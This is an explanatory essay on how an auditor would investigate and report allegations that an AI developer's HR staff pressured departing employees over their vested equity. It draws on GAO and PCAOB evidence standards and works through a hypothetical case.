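GAO's *Requirements* divides a finding into four elements: the criteria (what should happen), the condition (what does happen), the cause of the difference, and its effect or potential effect. An auditor needs only the elements the audit's objective requires. If the objective is to find out whether HR gave departing staff their full 21 days, for example, the auditor does not have to explain why anyone got less.

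Many apparent conflicts disappear when the auditor separates the criterion (what should happen) from the condition (what did happen). An exit agreement that protects equity is a criterion, and a departing employee's memory of a phone call is evidence of the condition, so both can be accurate. Conflicts between two people who remember the same call differently are harder to resolve.

### One remark, a repeated practice or a policy

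Suppose a leaver credibly reports that an HR employee told her she would lose her shares if she didn't sign. The auditor needs evidence about the other departures before calling this an isolated instance. If the auditor has examined those and found nothing similar, the remark may not belong in the main findings. GAO lets auditors raise less significant weaknesses in a separate letter to the organisation.

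The auditor needs evidence of similar conduct in several departures, from sources that do not depend on one another, to call it a repeated practice. GAO's *Report Content* requires auditors to relate the instances to the number of cases they examined, where appropriate, and to limit their conclusions if the results cannot be projected to other cases. If one HR employee made all the remarks, the practice is hers rather than the company's, unless she handles every departure.

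A single document can sometimes establish that a practice existed. The OpenAI email that called the equity warning "true for everyone" nearly does, though its author could have been wrong about what colleagues did.

To conclude that management directed a practice, the auditor needs evidence of an instruction, such as a slide or a chat message, or accounts from HR staff who each received it separately. To conclude that management tolerated a practice, the auditor has to show that someone with the power to stop it knew about it and had time to act, and that it continued. If the HR director received a complaint on 3 March about an employee's warning to a departing colleague, and the same employee repeated the warning on 20 April, the dates provide most of the evidence needed. If the director merely ought to have known, the auditor should report weak supervision instead.

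Neither GAO nor the PCAOB says how many cases make a practice. GAO leaves the amount of evidence to professional judgment, and asks whether it would persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable. An auditor could therefore choose a definition of "practice" that fits the answer she already prefers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI developers fix their questions and criteria before they know the results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. An auditor of offboarding could write down her questions and criteria in half a page.

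### When three accounts are really one

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that HR habitually warns leavers about their equity, and that such a habit would make a leaver four times as likely to report a warning. One report raises her estimate to about 31%. Three reports from people who have never discussed the subject raise it to about 88%, because together they multiply the odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4). But if the second and third leavers are only repeating what the first one told them, the estimate should stay near 31%.

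Most cases fall somewhere in between. A leaver who has compared experiences with a friend still remembers her own phone call, and talking to the friend may have reminded her of something true. Someone who has read an article about OpenAI's exit papers may describe a real remark in the article's words.

To judge how much two accounts overlap, the auditor can look for details that neither the article nor the friend could have supplied, such as what the HR employee said about a particular form. Anything a leaver wrote down before the article appeared, or before talking to the friend, is especially valuable. If two leavers share a mistake, such as believing that the equity plan gave them 30 days when it gave them 60, the auditor should ask each of them where the figure came from. One may have misinformed the other, or the same HR employee may have misinformed both, which would support the allegation.

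Denials can also come from a single source. The HR director, the general counsel and a board member may all tell the auditor that nobody threatened anyone, when they are all relying on the word of one HR manager. GAO considers testimony more reliable when it comes from an unbiased person with direct knowledge. Staff may also have a common interest. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites research on group dishonesty when people share a reward, and suggests that a rise in an AI company's market value could be such a reward.

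The PCAOB warns that auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by gathering more of the same type. After three similar interviews, an auditor would usually learn more from a dated text message than from a fourth interview.

### An allegation about equity

Suppose 30 people left an AI developer in one year. The auditor has interviewed 24 of them and read HR's emails about all 30. Colin, an HR manager, allegedly threatened leavers with the loss of their vested equity unless they signed an exit agreement that barred them from criticising the company. He handled ten of the departures, and the auditor has interviewed eight of those leavers. Three of them, Joan, Pavel and Beth, say he warned them by phone. A colleague of Colin's handled the other 20 departures, and none of the 16 leavers interviewed from that group reports a warning.

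Under the exit agreement, leavers keep their vested equity whether or not they sign, and nothing in the equity plan contradicts this. The auditor can judge the accounts against these terms. If Colin told anyone that they could lose shares by refusing to sign, he was wrong. Such a threat can still work on someone who has not read the clause or does not trust it, so the contract does not prove that he had no reason to make one, as the company might argue.

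The offboarding script does not mention equity, so it provides no evidence that the company told Colin to warn anyone, but it also did not forbid it. The script is mainly useful for explaining the cause.

The three leavers have direct knowledge of their own calls. Joan and Pavel worked in different offices and have never spoken to each other. Beth had lunch with Joan a week before being interviewed and used one of Joan's phrases in the interview. The auditor therefore has two independent accounts and a third that deserves less weight.

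In an email dated 10 June, Colin warned Pavel that his equity "could be affected" if HR did not have "everything back by Friday". Colin wrote the email at the time, and the auditor took it from the company's archive, so its authenticity is not in doubt. It links equity to a deadline, but "everything" might not include the exit agreement.

Colin accepts that he mentioned equity but says he never threatened anyone. He says he was chasing a share-transfer form, which the plan administrator needs to move a leaver's shares into her own account. His word alone cannot settle the matter, but his denial is useful because the auditor can test his explanation.

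If Colin was asking about the form, it should still have been missing at the time. The administrator's records show that Pavel's form arrived on 3 June, and an HR ticket shows that Colin logged it the next day. By 10 June the exit agreement was the only document Pavel had not returned. The auditor then checks the dates of the other two calls against the same records. Joan's form had also arrived before her call, but Beth's had not, so Beth may have misunderstood an ordinary reminder.

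The auditor still cannot tell what Colin intended, because he may have forgotten that the forms were in. A false warning given carelessly can frighten a leaver as much as one given deliberately, but the company might retrain a careless manager and discipline a dishonest one. The auditor should therefore call Colin's warning inaccurate rather than a threat, unless a message from him shows what he intended.

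The conclusion about Pavel depends on the email and the form:

| Evidence about Pavel | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The email exists and his form had already arrived | Colin gave him an inaccurate warning about signing |
| The email exists but his form was still missing | The email fits Colin's explanation, and Pavel may have misunderstood him |
| There is no email | Pavel and Colin disagree about a call that nobody recorded |

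Without the email, Joan and Pavel would still have described similar calls independently, and the dates of their forms would still be evidence against Colin's explanation. But Colin might then deny mentioning equity, and the dates would no longer help. The auditor could report that two leavers independently described warnings, that the manager denied them, and that no record showed which account was true.

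A message that Pavel sent a friend on the evening of the call would largely replace the email. If he lets the auditor read it on his phone but not copy it, the auditor has to consider how much that restriction reduces its reliability, as the PCAOB requires for evidence that outsiders supply with conditions. The gap in the script remains whether or not the allegation against Colin is upheld.

### The written finding

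With the email and the form records, the version for the company's board might read:

Under the exit agreement, leavers keep their vested equity whether or not they sign. Three of the eight leavers we interviewed from one HR manager's cases said he had warned them by phone that refusing to sign could cost them equity. He also wrote in an email to a leaver that equity "could be affected". He denies making any threat and says he was referring to a share-transfer form, but company records do not support that explanation for the email or for two of the calls. We conclude that he gave inaccurate warnings about equity in at least two departures. None of the 16 leavers we interviewed from his colleague's cases reported a warning, and we found no evidence that senior managers directed the warnings or knew of them. Such warnings could lead leavers to give up their freedom to speak about safety. The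 offboarding script has no rule on what staff may say about equity. We recommend that the head of HR add one and confirm to all 30 leavers in writing that their equity never depended on signing.

This finding describes a repeated practice by one manager, not the company, and rests on fairly thin evidence. It includes the 16 interviews that favour the company because GAO requires auditors to disclose significant facts whose omission could mislead readers. The word "threat" appears only in the manager's denial. GAO advises auditors to keep a balanced tone and avoid adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism the evidence does not support. It also suggests having an experienced auditor from outside the team check each fact against the evidence and confirm that the conclusions follow.

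The finding is not a claim that the company broke the law. GAO notes that a court may have to decide whether a particular act was illegal.

### What the company could say against it

The company will probably object first that former employees are biased. Some are, but so is Colin, who may lose his job. GAO also considers testimony more reliable from people who can speak freely than from people who may be intimidated. An employee answering questions in front of the company's lawyer may be less free than a former employee with written permission to talk. Bias also affects some statements more than others. Joan's resentment might colour her description of Colin's tone, but it cannot change the date her form arrived. If the only evidence comes from people with claims against the company, and no record bears on what they report, the objection holds and the auditor should present the evidence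 as an allegation.

The company might also argue that two or three cases do not make a practice. How many cases the auditor needs depends on the claim. Two well-supported warnings are enough to show that Colin did this more than once, but they are weak evidence about his colleague, whose leavers reported none. The objection is strongest when the auditor found the cases through complaints, because she then cannot estimate how common they are. But a rare warning can still be serious. One warning to a researcher who knows that a safety test failed may matter more to the public than ten to people who know nothing about the company's models.

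Finally, an auditor can report a finding even if the company never cancelled anyone's equity, though the company may argue that this means no one was harmed. GAO allows a finding to rest on a potential effect, and a warning about equity works when the leaver gives in, so the company never has to act on it. The recruiter experiment supports this reasoning, and the SEC penalised KBR without needing to find a witness who had been silenced.

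The company would still be right that a warning does not prove anyone stayed silent. If Joan and Pavel both criticised its safety work in public the following month, the auditor should report that as well. To claim that the warning kept someone silent, she would need to find a leaver who had something to report and withheld it at least partly because of the warning, and she would still be relying on that person's own explanation.

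### Protecting leavers and recording the company's reply

The finding quotes an email to Pavel, which the company can easily trace to him. But the auditor read the emails about all 30 leavers, so the quotation does not reveal that Pavel gave an interview. Writing that the manager "also put this warning to one of the three in writing" would have revealed it. For the same reason, the auditor should request the form records for all of Colin's leavers, not only for the three who reported a warning.

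A version for the public needs more care. The auditor could report that three of 24 interviewees described a warning, without mentioning that all three had dealt with the same manager. This protects the interviewees better but hides how concentrated the problem was, since it affected three of the eight interviewees from Colin's cases. GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* requires auditors to disclose that they have omitted something and why, and to check whether the omission could distort the results. One extra sentence would deal with both: "The reports were not evenly spread across HR staff, and we have omitted details that could identify interviewees." The auditor can give the full version only to the people who have to act on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

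The auditor should show the company a draft of the report before finishing it. GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* requires auditors to include the company's written comments, or a summary of them, in the report. If the company replies only in a meeting, the auditor writes a summary and lets the company check it. If the company refuses to comment, the auditor can publish anyway and note the refusal.

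The company's reply can change the finding. Suppose the company produces a message from the plan administrator showing that it had rejected Pavel's form on 9 June for a missing signature. Colin's email the next day would then make sense, and the auditor should withdraw that part of the finding. The auditor could no longer conclude that Colin gave at least two inaccurate warnings, since only Joan's case would remain.

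If the company writes that Colin is a respected colleague who would never pressure anyone, the auditor should print the comment and explain why it does not alter the finding. Brundage and colleagues want to give companies fixed opportunities to correct errors and add evidence, with arbitration for disputes the review cannot settle, so that companies cannot wear auditors down through repeated redrafting.

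### "No evidence found" and evidence of no pressure

Suppose none of the 24 interviewees had reported a warning and no email had mentioned equity. The auditor could write that she found no evidence of pressure. Saying that the company put no pressure on departing staff would be a much bigger claim. Six of them never gave an interview, nobody recorded the phone calls, and some of those who talked may have held back.

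*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* gives another reason for current staff to be guarded. If a review revealed that the company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly, it could help someone prove negligence in court.

To support the bigger claim, the auditor would need evidence that she would be unlikely to find if the company had pressured people. Recordings of every exit call would be ideal, though few companies will have them. More realistically, leavers who refused to sign might produce letters from HR assuring them that their shares were safe, and the share register might show that they later sold on the same terms as everyone else. Leavers might also recall, unprompted, that HR had urged them to take their time and see a lawyer. Even this evidence would cover only the leavers and the kinds of pressure she examined.

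The wording of the auditor's conclusion should let readers judge how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues give a model conclusion for a short technical audit, which begins, "Within our three-week evaluation using API access, we found no evidence". In an audit of departures, the auditor could write: "We interviewed 24 of 30 leavers and read HR's emails about all 30. We found no evidence of warnings about equity. We could not examine phone calls."

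Ratings based on published documents need the same caution. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for a strong "speak-up culture". The score reflects xAI's written safety framework, in which the company promises staff anonymous internal reporting, protection from retaliation, and whistleblower protections if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The score may be fair for the text, which the assessment itself described as light on detail.

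But the framework does not mention Benjamin De Kraker's claim that xAI threatened to dismiss him over a post about its Grok model. The dispute does not show that xAI broke its promises, because it concerned a public post about coding rather than a report to an agency.
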